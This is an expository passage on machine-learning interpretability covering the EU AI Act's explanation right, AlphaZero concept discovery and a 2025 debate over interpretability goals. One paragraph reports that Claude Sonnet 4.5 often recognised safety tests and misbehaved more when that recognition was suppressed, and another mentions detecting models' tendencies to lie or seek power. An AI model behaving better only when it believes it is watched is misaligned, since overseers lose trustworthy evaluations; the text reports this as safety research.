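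Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a more specific right, which lets a person ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions that are based on certain high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and that have legal or similarly serious effects on the person. The explanation describes a decision procedure that may include human judgement, so a bank could provide it without knowing what any hidden unit does.

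The Act's general starting date was August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some, August 2028. Article 86 applies to the same category of systems, so it may have little practical effect until then.

The people who test models before release now do most of the verification. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model often remarked during safety tests that a scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to ordinary use. The researchers suppressed internal directions associated with recognising a test and ran some of the scenarios again. The model then misbehaved more often in some of them, which suggests that recognising the tests had improved its behaviour.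 But suppressing a direction can also disturb parts of the network that have nothing to do with tests.

An audit of this kind can find faults but, like most rule extraction, cannot prove that there are none. Proofs exist only for narrow properties, such as those that α,β-CROWN checks. The aim of better generalisation has changed in the same way as verification. When researchers traced an early Claude model's Russian answers to badly translated training data, they did what the 1995 survey suggested an experienced reader of rules might do.

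Scientific discovery has produced the most direct success. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind, with the other researchers on *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for chess ideas that people did not already know in AlphaZero, a program that had learned entirely by playing against itself. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They compared the positions along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with those along worse lines, and looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two.
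2. They discarded directions that another network could not learn from example positions.
3. They discarded directions that representations of human games already explained well.
4. They gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles.

All four players did better on the new puzzles than they had at the start. The sample was small, and the researchers compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so practice may explain some of the gain. But the second and third steps dealt with two problems in earlier work, where a pattern in the activations might be impossible to teach or already familiar.

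The grandmasters learned from examples, and the study produced no rules, only the researchers' tentative descriptions of the concepts. According to the 1995 survey, discoveries would take the form of rules, but Diederich later wrote that a typical example can produce understanding when a theoretical account has failed.

The aim of supplying rules for expert systems lapsed, as Diederich had suspected by 2008. It depended on seeing a network as a way to fill a rule base, which would then perform the task. Companies now usually deploy the network itself, and language models learn from specialists' writing without anyone interviewing the specialists.

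### The dispute over how much to attempt

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the ideal tool to a brain scan that would reveal a model's problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most such problems by 2027. He thought very powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027 and worried about using it without understanding it better. Recent progress on features and circuits made him optimistic that researchers could succeed given enough time.

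Researchers at Google DeepMind were becoming less confident in the same methods, and a month earlier had given sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues there published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which they gave up complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They proposed starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a task that would measure their progress, and trying the simplest method first, even if it was only a well-chosen prompt.

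Their main reason was that researchers can spend years improving their results on a measure that turns out to mean little. Sparse autoencoders, for example, became better at rebuilding activations without becoming reliably more useful than probes. A task with a clear result exposes this kind of failure much sooner. But such a task needs a known right answer, and an auditor may be looking for a fault that nobody has thought of. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, defended the older goal that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

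In practice the two positions were closer than they sound. Amodei's target for 2027 was to detect problems, which does not require explaining every part of a model. Nanda and his colleagues cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the work they wanted to see, because the researchers had started from an urgent problem and solved it with a fairly simple technique. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much effort to put into understanding that has no immediate use.

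Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned in 2024 that if people concerned about AI safety lost faith in mechanistic interpretability, many researchers might leave the field and some of the funding could go with them. Nanda's team stayed in the field and kept studying the inside of language models, but changed what it would accept as progress.
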